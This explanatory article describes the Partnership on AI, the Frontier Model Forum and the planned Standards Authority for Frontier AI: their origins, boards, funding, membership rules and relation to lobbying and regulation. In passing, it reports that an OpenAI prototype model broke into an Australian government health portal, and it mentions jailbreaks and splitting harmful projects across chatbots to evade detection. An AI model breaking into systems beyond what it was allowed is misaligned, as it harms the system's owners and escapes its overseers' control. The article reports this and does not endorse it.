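# Industry-led AI safety bodies: the Partnership on AI, the Frontier Model Forum and their record

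## What an industry-led AI safety body is

An industry-led AI safety body is an organisation that competing AI companies set up and largely fund to work on safety problems they share. Two such bodies are the Partnership on AI (PAI) and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded PAI in 2016, according to PAI's *Progress Through Partnership*, and academic, civil society and media organisations joined later. Civil society organisations are neither companies nor governments, and include human rights and consumer groups. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the FMF in July 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Its members are all companies, and it deals with frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time.

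Unlike the FMF, PAI is a multi-stakeholder body, in which companies, civil society and academics all have a formal place. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to write safety standards for frontier AI companies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation of the plan on 15 September 2026.

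### How it differs from its neighbours

Government institutes and formal standards organisations do work that sounds similar. A government institute answers to ministers and spends public money. The US institute, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluates models itself, although ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports doubts among industry insiders about its expertise and funding. A formal standards organisation, such as the International Organization for Standardization, has national standards bodies as members and publishes its documents after rounds of comment and voting. Laws and contracts routinely cite these documents. PAI guidelines and FMF technical reports have no comparable standing, though people who draft formal standards may borrow from them.

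An industry-led safety body is harder to distinguish from a lobbying association. Lobbyists try to win laws that suit their clients, and the Frontier Model Forum states that it "does not engage in lobbying". But its executive director testified to Congress in June 2026 about the need for trusted channels to pass information about AI risks from industry to the public and policymakers (Meserole, 2026). PAI holds policy forums and contributed to drafting the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Giving lawmakers technical evidence is different from asking them to vote a particular way, but it shapes what they vote on, and companies with an interest in the result have paid for the FMF's work.

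The most developed form of a single company's safety policy is the frontier AI framework, also called a safety framework, in which a developer publishes which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. The developer picks a dangerous capability, such as practical help with making a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, the level at which that capability calls for more scrutiny or stronger protection. It then tests new models against the threshold and promises extra safeguards for any model that reaches it. Each company writes its own framework. The FMF compares the companies' approaches and publishes advice on how to write and apply these frameworks well, and its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) claims a "key role" in pioneering them.

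Much of a framework consists of voluntary commitments, which are public promises by a company that no law specifically enforces. A company that breaks one may still violate general laws, such as those against misleading consumers. A recent example is the Trump administration's AI accord, which six companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the milestones the two sides set in December 2026. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by 31 January 2027, though it is hard to hold them to an aim.

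### Why competitors would pool safety work

Suppose two companies are each close to releasing a similar model, and each could spend another three months on testing. If both do, neither falls behind. If only one does, it pays for the testing and its rival releases first. Both may therefore skip the tests, even if each would prefer that both ran them.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, explain in detail how competition can lead companies to cut safety work. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's worsens, so the others cut theirs too. The companies end up in roughly the order they would have had anyway, but with riskier systems. This is a collective action problem: all the participants would be better off if they cooperated,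 yet each believes that it is in its interest not to. The argument depends on the assumption that being first is at least moderately valuable. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better in other markets, and they present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases.

Drug companies, like AI companies, gain from reaching the market early, but they do not race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market pressure have together made drug companies bear more of the cost of their own failures. AI companies face weaker versions of all four. Customers cannot inspect a complex model for safety, regulators struggle to measure its risks, and the harm may fall on people who never bought the product.

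A company also has reason to care how its rivals behave, since one firm's accident can hurt them all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) compares the danger to Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant whose 1979 accident damaged public trust in the whole industry. Most of the harm from a developer's carelessness falls on its competitors, so each developer has an incentive to free-ride on the caution of the rest. Events in Australia in 2026 show how incidents at some firms might affect others. After hacking incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the government announced mandatory safeguards and a new regulator (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). The rules will also apply to AI companies operating in the country that had no part in those incidents.

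Some threats are also hard to see from inside one company. A jailbreak, a reproducible way of getting a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent, may work on several companies' models with little change, so the company that finds it first can warn the others. Or someone might split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and take each to a different chatbot, so that no single provider sees much to worry about. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* calls the exchange of information on such risks a "critical need" that the Forum's own sharing channel meets.

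How far does all this support a joint body in particular? Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make cooperation likelier:

- the companies trust one another;
- they gain a lot if all of them cooperate;
- they lose a lot if none does;
- a company that cooperates alone loses little;
- a company that cheats gains little.

Regular meetings between companies' safety staff can plausibly build trust, and shared research makes it easier to be careful. But the gain from cheating shrinks only if somebody can detect and penalize companies that cut corners, and a discussion group can do neither. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* starts from the same shared risk but proposes compulsory insurance, with the insurer acting as the industry's central overseer. So one can accept the whole case for coordination and still think a voluntary association is the wrong way to achieve it.

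Cooperation between rivals also needs defending, because antitrust law exists to stop companies from colluding against their customers. Askell and colleagues argue that companies can agree to maintain an acceptable level of safety work while still competing in research and development.

### Why outsiders distrust the arrangement

Member companies fund the FMF through fees, and their representatives sit on its board. The FMF concentrates on severe risks to public safety, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Its four workstreams cover biology, cyber risks, the security of the models themselves and frontier AI frameworks. A consumer group worried about biased credit decisions or a trade union worried about jobs would find no workstream to join, whereas PAI's first working groups, in 2018, included fairness and labour. There is a fair defence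 of the FMF's narrower list, since developers have knowledge of these subjects that few others have, but the companies chose the list themselves.

*From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that policymakers should not rely on industry self-regulation for frontier AI. Developers' incentives do not fully match the public interest, and without regulation the market will probably push them to invest too little in safety. Their systems can do more harm to other people than the developers could pay for in compensation. Democratic governments also ought to have a say over a technology with such large effects on society. Cooperation among companies addresses only part of this. Even if it works perfectly, it brings the industry only to the level of safety that companies prefer when they don't have to worry about competitors, and the public might want a higher one. Askell and colleagues believe that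 many AI companies would prefer risk levels closer to the social optimum, and how much cooperation can achieve depends heavily on whether they are right.

Outsiders also suspect that companies set up such bodies to head off legislation, though the planning of SAFA does not seem at first to fit that suspicion. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) first reported that the companies meant to go ahead without government oversight. Citing that report, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says they had originally wanted a body with federal oversight, until a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the report, adds that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards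 among themselves before the government did more. It also cites a sceptical person who had worked with the FMF, who said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worry about a risk by founding a new organisation. On that view, an industry body can take the place of a law even when its founders had asked for a law.

Some of the distrust comes from inside the industry. Critics of SAFA fear it could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers who release their models openly and might have little part in writing the standards. ETV Bharat reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to answer for its own products. Yet Meta is one of the six current members listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*. Joining a body that publishes advice evidently commits a company to less than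 joining one that sets standards would.

### What these bodies produce

The most visible product of these bodies is guidance, which companies can adopt, adapt or ignore. PAI has published recommendations on subjects from synthetic media to the release of large general-purpose models. The FMF issues short briefs and longer technical reports, including a May 2025 brief on when a model's biological capabilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

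They may also pay for research. The FMF does this mainly through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million fund to which its four founding companies and several philanthropic donors contributed. One grant supported a 322-question test of how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. A good test of this kind is useful to every developer and to regulators, so any one company has little reason to bear the whole cost.

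The FMF handles most of the exchange of information. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against confusing this with incident reporting, which it describes as happening after an incident, within a set period, and typically running one way, from industry to an authority. The agreement placed no duty on OpenAI, a founding member of the FMF, to warn the Australian government when one of its prototype models broke into a government health statistics portal in June 2026. OpenAI alerted the government only in September, by a message to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times.

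A joint body can also let outsiders be heard, to varying degrees. PAI admits them as partners, and organisations such as the BBC and the human rights group WITNESS helped start its work on manipulated media. The FMF invites outside biosafety experts to working groups that inform its briefs. These experts can contribute knowledge, but they are not members and so cannot object as members to how the companies use it.

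These bodies have mostly lacked the power to check whether members keep the rules and to penalise those that do not. Neither PAI's timeline of its first ten years nor the FMF's annual report mentions a sanction against a member, though celebratory documents would be unlikely to include one. PAI now plans a public hub where organisations report their own actions and an annual study of whether those actions have had results. This would add some monitoring but no penalties. SAFA's plans go further. They are modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms, which writes rules for its members and polices them under a government regulator. But nobody has yet set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have, as Stan notes, and the current plan leaves out the government regulator.

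Other joint efforts are closely related. MLCommons is an engineering consortium of companies and academics that builds shared benchmarks for AI systems. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance with universities and other companies to promote open AI development. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which grew out of conversations among PAI members in 2019, writes a technical standard for recording where a picture, video or other file came from.

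| Body | Date | Founders | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI (PAI) | 2016 | Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft | Steer AI development towards good outcomes for people and society |
| Frontier Model Forum (FMF) | July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Identify best practices, advance safety research and share information about frontier AI |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) | Planned; OpenAI confirmed the joint work in September 2026, and the founders hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Set standards for testing before release, for reporting safety incidents and for certifying outside auditors |

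## How the companies set the two bodies up

### Private talks and a public launch

The Partnership on AI grew out of conversations between researchers at rival companies. Four weeks before the launch, Markoff (2016) reported in the New York Times article *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* that staff from Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had been meeting to discuss practical matters such as AI's effects on jobs and transport. He also reported a more self-interested motive, which was that people in the industry worried regulators would impose rules on their AI work. They wanted a framework for a "self-policing organization", though it was not yet clear how one would function.

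Before the companies had announced anything, mathbabe attacked the secrecy of their talks in a blog post of 3 September, *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings* (2016). Markoff's sources were anonymous, and outsiders could not learn how people at five very powerful companies decided what counted as harm or who suffered it.

On 28 September 2016 the companies announced a non-profit, the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. It would help the public understand AI, and would research and recommend best practices on subjects including fairness, privacy, transparency and reliability. *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (Parloff, 2016) quotes the announcement as saying that the partnership did not intend to lobby. The interim co-chairs were Eric Horvitz, who ran a Microsoft research lab, and Mustafa Suleyman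 of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought in 2014. *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) lists Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI research, and Francesca Rossi, a research scientist at IBM, among the other leaders.

The founders also published eight tenets, which members "believe in and endeavor to uphold". In shortened form, the Partnership on AI's *Tenets* hold that AI companies and researchers should:

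1. seek to make AI benefit and empower as many people as possible;
2. educate the public, listen to it and answer its questions;
3. support open research and dialogue on AI's ethical, social, economic and legal implications;
4. be accountable to a broad range of stakeholders;
5. involve the business community, so that the concerns of particular fields get a hearing;
6. maximise AI's benefits and address its challenges, for example by protecting privacy, making systems reliable and opposing uses that would violate human rights or international conventions;
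7. make the workings of AI systems understandable to people;
8. build cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers.

The promise to oppose certain uses of AI is the closest the tenets come to a prohibition. None of the tenets names a product, a test or a deadline, so an outsider would struggle to show that a member had broken one. Horvitz described some of the drafting in Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016). He had felt free to make decisions for Microsoft, but sensed that other companies were putting the drafts through legal review to see what the wording might mean for business. He did not think anybody felt that the final wording was a compromise. Legal caution may help to explain why the tenets are so general, although five companies with such different products would probably have written general tenets anyway.

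Horvitz told Xconomy that the founders wanted a joint body because research into AI's social and ethical consequences had fallen behind as companies competed. Askell and colleagues later made a similar argument about racing. Horvitz gave the example of a system that learns from data with hidden biases and then makes biased decisions. Its designers may not notice the biases until somebody else points them out. The Partnership could ask outside researchers how to find such biases and fix them across the industry.

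### Praise, suspicion and the founders' answer

Many academics welcomed the launch. Greg Hager, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, hoped that it would bring new resources to university research. In *World's Largest Technology Companies Create Historic Partnership on AI*, he noted that only about 10% of the money for academic computing research came from industry, a share that had barely changed in over a decade. The Partnership on AI's *About Us* page carries warm statements from Yoshua Bengio, Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others. New organisations naturally publish friendly reactions, but one of these, from Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, also touches on why other people were uneasy. It describes a small number of large corporations as the "powerhouses" behind advanced AI.

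Journalists were more suspicious of the companies' motives. Parloff thought the project aimed, at least in part, to defuse public fears about AI. In his launch statement, Amazon's Ralf Herbrich talked openly of improving "customer trust". Drawing on Markoff's article, MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Code of Ethics for Smart Machines* said that the companies wanted to head off government regulation as much as to guard against misuse. None of this proves that the founders were insincere about ethics, since a company can want both better practices and fewer laws, and the tenets would serve either purpose.

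The founders responded mainly by promising to share control. Horvitz described the Partnership as a "fiercely independent" non-profit that would deliberate in public, and its launch press release promised equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate board members. But the five companies were funding it, having pledged an undisclosed sum for several years. On regulation, Horvitz said that research the Partnership supported might help policymakers see where rules were appropriate.

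### Apple, the non-profits and Baidu

Apple joined on 27 January 2017. Business Insider's *Apple has confirmed it is joining the Partnership on AI* reported that the founders had invited Apple at the outset and that it had at first refused. The Partnership said Apple had been collaborating since before the launch and was now formalising its membership as a "founding member". The two accounts are compatible, since Apple could have taken part in the talks without wanting its name on the announcement. Tom Gruber, who led development of Siri, said an active role would benefit Apple, its customers and the industry (Vanian, 2017, *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group*).

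When Apple joined, the Partnership on AI also added its first six board members from outside the founding companies, including people from the American Civil Liberties Union and the University of California at Berkeley. Another of the six was Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, who later spoke for Anthropic at the launch of the Frontier Model Forum.

The Partnership on AI opened its membership more widely on 16 May 2017, when it admitted 22 organisations, 14 of them non-profits. Data & Society (2017), a research institute, announced that day that it was joining. The other non-profits included Human Rights Watch, UNICEF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. The eight companies included Intel, Sony and eBay. The Partnership also planned working groups on best practices, a fellowship for people at non-profits who wanted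 to work on AI and society, a prize for research papers and a series of "grand challenges" for socially useful AI.

Sources differ on whether the Partnership was a multi-stakeholder body from the start. Its first executive director, Terah Lyons, told Congress that its founders had designed it as one "from the outset" (Lyons 2018, *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*). The Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the new board members of 2017 "expanded" it into one. The press release supports Lyons about the design. But the companies had chosen the name, the first aims and the tenets before any civil society organisation joined, and the newcomers signed up to a text they had not negotiated.

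Baidu, the Chinese search company, joined on 16 October 2018, according to the Partnership on AI (2018). It was the first Chinese member, and Lyons called any discussion of AI's future without China "an incomplete conversation". CNN (2018) pointed out that technology was central to the trade war between the United States and China at the time, and that China had banned some of the Partnership's other members.

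Baidu left in June 2020, after about 20 months, as *Baidu ends participation in AI alliance as US-China relations deteriorate* (2020) reported. The Partnership lost its only member from China. Baidu cited financial pressures. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, which draws on reporting by Wired, puts the fee for companies at a few hundred thousand dollars and Baidu's 2019 revenue at $15.4 billion. Even a $500,000 fee would have been about 0.003% of that revenue, so cost alone is a weak explanation. The experts in the same account thought that tension between the US and China mattered more, which fits the timing but remains their inference. In a statement that IndiaAI quotes, Baidu said it was still discussing renewing its membership.

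### The White House clause and the Frontier Model Forum

In 2016 the companies had worried that governments would intervene, but by 2023 the American government wanted them to form or join a shared body. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft (PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, 2023). Anthropic and OpenAI also made the commitments.

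The second of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) covers information sharing. The companies promise to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" through which they can develop and adopt shared standards and best practices for frontier AI safety. They can also use it to exchange information about new capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and to set up technical working groups. The companies promise to engage closely with governments, civil society and academics "as appropriate".

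The clause did not require the companies to start a new body or to limit its membership to companies. They could have used an existing organisation, and an obvious candidate was the Partnership on AI, which Google and Microsoft had founded and OpenAI had joined.

Five days later, on 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. They gave it four objectives:

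- to advance safety research and make independent, standardised evaluations of models possible;
- to identify best practices for developing and releasing frontier models, and help the public understand the technology;
- to share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies;
- to support applications of AI to large social problems.

The announcement does not mention the previous week's White House commitments, but the two are plainly related. Both define frontier models as models more capable than the most advanced existing ones, which, taken literally, excludes every model then on the market. The Forum's fourth objective also gives climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats as examples, in the same words and order as the eighth White House commitment.

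It is harder to tell whether the White House caused the companies to set up the Forum. Five days is not long for four competitors to agree on objectives and conditions of membership, so they had probably started talking earlier, and the clause may describe a plan that the administration already knew about. But the companies had not yet settled the charter, governance or funding, and they could have written a short statement of intent within five days.

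For the first year, the founders promised to work on best practices, research and secure channels for sharing information. The planned research was technical and included adversarial robustness (keeping a model safe when people try to trick it), mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check). They also wanted to build a public library of tests for frontier models.

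In *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, the journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré called the Forum "mostly symbolic" because the government could not punish anyone for breaking the Forum's rules. At that point the Forum had no rules, only plans to identify good practice, so her objection applies better to relying on such a body than to the body itself. She also observed that Meta and Elon Musk's new company, xAI, were absent, and that all the founders had a financial incentive to release products. The White House commitments had a similar gap, since some of them called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

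The founders had answered part of this in advance. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said in the announcement that AI needed oversight and governance, and the companies presented the Forum as only "one vehicle" for work on safety. They would appoint an advisory board with varied backgrounds and planned to consult civil society and governments within weeks on "the design of the Forum". The Forum's own website has a nearly identical sentence, but with "the work of the Forum" instead. The difference may be only an edit, but consultation on the design could have covered whether civil society should have seats, which consultation on the work would treat as settled.

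The companies chose Chris Meserole as the Forum's executive director. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, which addressed part of Harrison Dupré's complaint about absent companies. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said membership would let Meta work with the other members on best practices to keep its products and models safe. MediaPost's *Meta And Amazon Join Frontier Model Forum For AI Safety* repeated the critics' view that the Forum's goals lacked specifics, and added that its commitments sidestepped stricter proposals in Congress. One of those bills, the No Robot Bosses Act, dealt with AI at work, which the Forum had not addressed.

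### What changed between 2016 and 2023

The meaning of "safety" shifted between the launch of the Partnership on AI and that of the Frontier Model Forum. When the Partnership wrote about safety-critical AI, its examples were health care and transport, where a wrong diagnosis or a bad driving decision could injure someone. Its other themes were fairness, jobs, how people and AI systems work together, AI's influence on society and its use for social good. The Partnership's goals did mention "containment", but concern about very powerful systems was marginal at the time. In 2016 Parloff classed job losses as a rational fear and superhuman machines as an irrational or at least premature one. When the Forum launched in 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that companies must ensure AI "remains under human control".

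The maker of a diagnostic tool can study the mistakes it makes in its one job. General-purpose models answer questions on almost anything, so their makers also have to consider what a malicious user could do with the answers. The White House therefore asked companies to test whether their models could help people build biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems, and whether the models could copy themselves. It still asked them to test for bias and discrimination, and another of its commitments covered research on privacy and fairness. The Forum's founders took up only part of this agenda. Their announcement refers to "a wide range of potential risks" but does not mention bias, jobs or privacy. The Forum now concentrates on weapons and cyberattacks, which is a narrower focus than the companies announced.

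The two bodies also had different public representatives. Research leaders were the public face of the Partnership in 2016, and Horvitz traced the Partnership to "early discussions among colleagues". In 2023, the Forum's founders quoted a chief executive, a company president and two heads of global affairs. By then, AI safety had become a matter for senior executives and part of the companies' dealings with governments.

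Non-profits had a formal place in the Partnership but not in the Forum. The Partnership's founders responded to the accusation of self-policing by offering outsiders half of the board seats. The Forum's founders offered consultation and an advisory board, and they did not explain in the announcement why civil society could not join. They stressed their own technical expertise, and Makanju said that the Forum was well placed "to act quickly". A handful of companies can agree faster than dozens of organisations with different purposes, and they may speak more freely about weaknesses in their safeguards when fewer people are listening. Both advantages help companies exchange warnings, but they are weaker reasons for excluding outsiders from decisions about which risks to work on, where speed and secrecy matter less.

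When the companies announced the Forum, they praised the Partnership on AI and promised to look for ways to support it. They did not present the Forum as a replacement. After Amazon and Meta joined, the Forum included four of the five companies that had launched the Partnership in 2016, all except IBM.

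## Who governs, who pays and who may join

### A charity and a trade association

The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum are both American non-profits, but they have different tax statuses. PAI is a 501(c)(3) charity, and donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, according to ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*. The FMF is a 501(c)(6), the class for chambers of commerce and trade associations.

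Neither charities nor trade associations pay income tax on money they raise for their missions. A charity must serve the public, and lobbying can be only a small part of its work. A trade association serves the common interests of an industry and may lobby without limit. Its members cannot deduct their dues as charitable gifts, but they can usually deduct them as a business expense, except for any share spent on lobbying.

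The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* promises "public benefits" from its work on safety. The founders made this promise voluntarily; tax law would let the FMF work only on problems that affect AI developers alone.

### The two boards

PAI's founders promised equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate directors. The first board fits that promise, as the 2017 tax return lists six directors from the founding companies and six from outside them. Dario Amodei of OpenAI counted as an outsider because OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory. It has since become a direct competitor of Google and Microsoft, so the non-profit seats did not always go to people without a stake in the industry.

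It is harder to tell whether the balance has lasted. The Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, lists 19 voting board members, 17 of them as independent. On this form, "independent" means roughly that the organisation does not pay the director or do business with them. All four directors listed as independent on the FMF's first return represented its founding companies. PAI's return does not give directors' employers, but the directors include Francesca Rossi of IBM and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, alongside people from outside the industry. Every return from 2017 to 2023 lists Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as chair, so one of the founding companies held the most prominent seat for seven years, whatever the balance of votes.

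PAI has had two chief executives. Terah Lyons left in January 2021, and Rebecca Finlay, who was already on the board, became acting executive director before taking the job permanently that year. PAI had 28 employees in 2024.

The FMF has a simpler board, to which each voting member appoints one director, according to a copy of its first return on the data site Siviq. Its annual report lists six directors, one from each company. Four work in policy or external affairs: Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy, a director of AI policy at Meta and the head of frontier policy at Google DeepMind. Amazon's director comes from its cloud business. Microsoft's is Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, who sat on both boards in 2024. None of the six has a title that suggests they lead a research team, although the FMF presents technical expertise as its main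 strength. The technical staff in its working groups may supply that expertise, but they answer to a board whose members mostly deal with governments in their jobs.

### Joining the Partnership on AI

According to its FAQ, the Partnership on AI does not require partners to be a minimum size or to have technical skills. Partners endorse its tenets, which are too general to exclude many applicants. Businesses pay dues, but non-profits do not.

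With membership so open, PAI kept growing after its first large intake in May 2017. The FAQ page, which dates from about 2021, when Finlay was acting head, gives only a minimum of more than 50 members.

### Joining the Frontier Model Forum

The FMF's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, confirmed the list to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026. To join, a company has to meet three criteria, which the Frontier Model Forum sets out on its membership page:

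1. **Capability.** The company shows that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models, or to deploy them at scale.
2. **Safety record.** It publicly acknowledges that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publishes guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. It shows that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their lives, and that a review may delay or suspend a release. It also supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society.
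3. **Contribution.** It agrees to take part in the FMF's workshops and activities, and to support its work financially for at least three years.

The safety criterion is more demanding than anything in PAI's tenets, because an outsider can check whether a company has published guidelines. But while a company must have a review process that could stop a release, it need not show that the process has ever done so. The membership page also describes no later check on whether members still meet the criteria, and no procedure for expelling those that do not. A company could therefore weaken its safety policy after joining without any stated consequence for its membership.

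A company can meet the capability criterion through its resources before it has released a frontier model. A cloud provider that mainly runs models built by others could also qualify under the phrase "or deploy".

The FMF has replaced its founders' definition of a frontier model and now defines one as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The FMF chose a definition that covers more than the current state of the art so that more developers could contribute to its work.

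To meet the definition in October 2026, Anthropic, a member, needs models that beat those in wide use since October 2025 or earlier. According to Meserole's testimony, the best models scored roughly 60% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, at the start of 2025 and around 80% at the start of 2026, while Anthropic reported 93% for its Mythos model. Mythos therefore beats even the models of early 2026, which are too recent to count in the comparison. It was also the first model to complete every task in CyBench, which tests how well an AI agent can find and exploit security flaws on its own. Anthropic passes comfortably on these two tests, one of software engineering and one of cybersecurity, but the definition calls for a range of tests.

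xAI, Elon Musk's company, is outside the Forum. It does not need to match Mythos to qualify. It needs a model better than the best ones in wide use a year ago, so a developer can trail the leaders by several months and still count as being at the frontier. On SWE-bench Verified, a score near 80% would probably be enough. xAI very likely meets that standard, and American officials already treat its models as worth inspecting: Meserole cites a Guardian report from May 2026 on agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to review models before their public release. Capability is therefore unlikely to be what keeps xAI out. It might fall short on the safety criterion, or it might simply not want to join.

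### Where PAI's money comes from

Companies' dues and foundation grants provide most of PAI's income. These contributions made up 93% of the $9.0 million total in 2024, and rent made up another 6%. The table shows PAI's finances in millions of dollars, as recorded by ProPublica.

| Year | Income | Spending | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | +6.6 | 6.6 |
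| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | +7.3 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | −1.1 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | −0.8 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | −2.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | −1.4 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | −1.5 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | +0.7 | 7.2 |

PAI raised far more than it could spend in its first two years, then ran a deficit for five years in a row. The deficits totaled $7.3 million and used up more than half of its reserves. Its result improved in 2024 because contributions rose from $5.9 million to $8.4 million, not because it cut spending.

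PAI's tax returns show how concentrated its funding is, but not how much it depends on particular companies, because American charities can keep donors' names out of the public copies. To keep its status as a publicly supported charity automatically, PAI must get at least a third of its support from the public over five years. The calculation counts each donor's gifts only up to 2% of total support, with exceptions for governments and other publicly supported charities. PAI's total support from 2020 to 2024 was $35.0 million, so the cap was about $700,000 per donor. The portions of gifts above the cap came to $15.0 million. Public support was $18.4 million, or 52% of the total, well above the required third.

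The $15.0 million matters more here than the pass, because it means that donors who each gave over $700,000 supplied at least 45% of PAI's contributions in those five years. Their real share was higher, since the $15.0 million leaves out the first $700,000 from each of them. Some of these donors may be foundations, but PAI's regular corporate members are probably among them too, because a company paying the few hundred thousand dollars a year that Baidu reportedly faced would exceed $700,000 within a few years.

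### Where the Forum's money comes from

The FMF runs on its members' fees and reports operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. The 2024 figure matches the $2 million in membership dues on its first return, which covers July 2023 to June 2024.

The FMF's website gives no price for membership, but the totals suggest a flat fee of $500,000 a year. At that rate, four founders would pay $2 million. Amazon and Meta joined near the end of that financial year, and six members would pay $3 million. The first return shows that the FMF was still owed exactly $500,000 at the end of June 2024, which looks like one company's fee. If this is right, the three-year minimum commits a new member to about $1.5 million, which would matter to a start-up but hardly to the companies that have joined so far.

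The FMF spent only $1.03 million in its first year, about half of what it received. Meserole started in October 2023 and the second employee in March 2024, so the FMF had few salaries to pay for much of the year. It spent $202,000 on legal fees and $165,000 on advertising. Its tax return shows no grants, because the Meridian Institute then managed the AI Safety Fund. The return also records no independent audit and no whistleblower policy, which is easier to excuse in an organisation with two staff than it would be now.

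The annual report divides spending into programmes, administration and development. Programmes accounted for 55% of spending in the 2024 financial year and 61% in 2025, while administration fell from 42% to 35%. Development, which in the first return covers fees and the admission of new members, rose from 3% to 4%. PAI put 76% of its 2024 spending into programmes, but it had been running for much longer, and organisations have some freedom in how they classify their costs.

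### The advisory board

In July 2023 the founders promised an advisory board. It was meant to help guide the FMF's strategy and priorities, according to the Longterm Wiki's summary of Microsoft's announcement. The board was the only permanent place in the FMF's structure that the founders had offered to people from outside the companies.

There is no public sign that the FMF ever created the advisory board. The FMF's description of its governance mentions only an executive director and an operating board of company representatives. The annual report lists the directors but no advisers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page goes back to the launch, and its news items cover new members, grants and the executive director's appointment, but no advisory board. The FMF could have set one up privately, but outsiders would then not know who sat on it or what they advised, which would defeat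 much of its purpose.

The FMF consults outside biosafety experts on technical questions within workstreams that the companies have already chosen. An advisory board on strategy could have questioned the choice of workstreams.

### Whether the two bodies lobby

PAI says it is "not a lobbying organization" and intends to be a resource to policymakers, while the FMF denies outright that it lobbies. Whether either statement is true depends on what counts as lobbying. Under US tax law, lobbying mostly means trying to influence legislation, and generally doesn't include answering a government agency's open request for comments.

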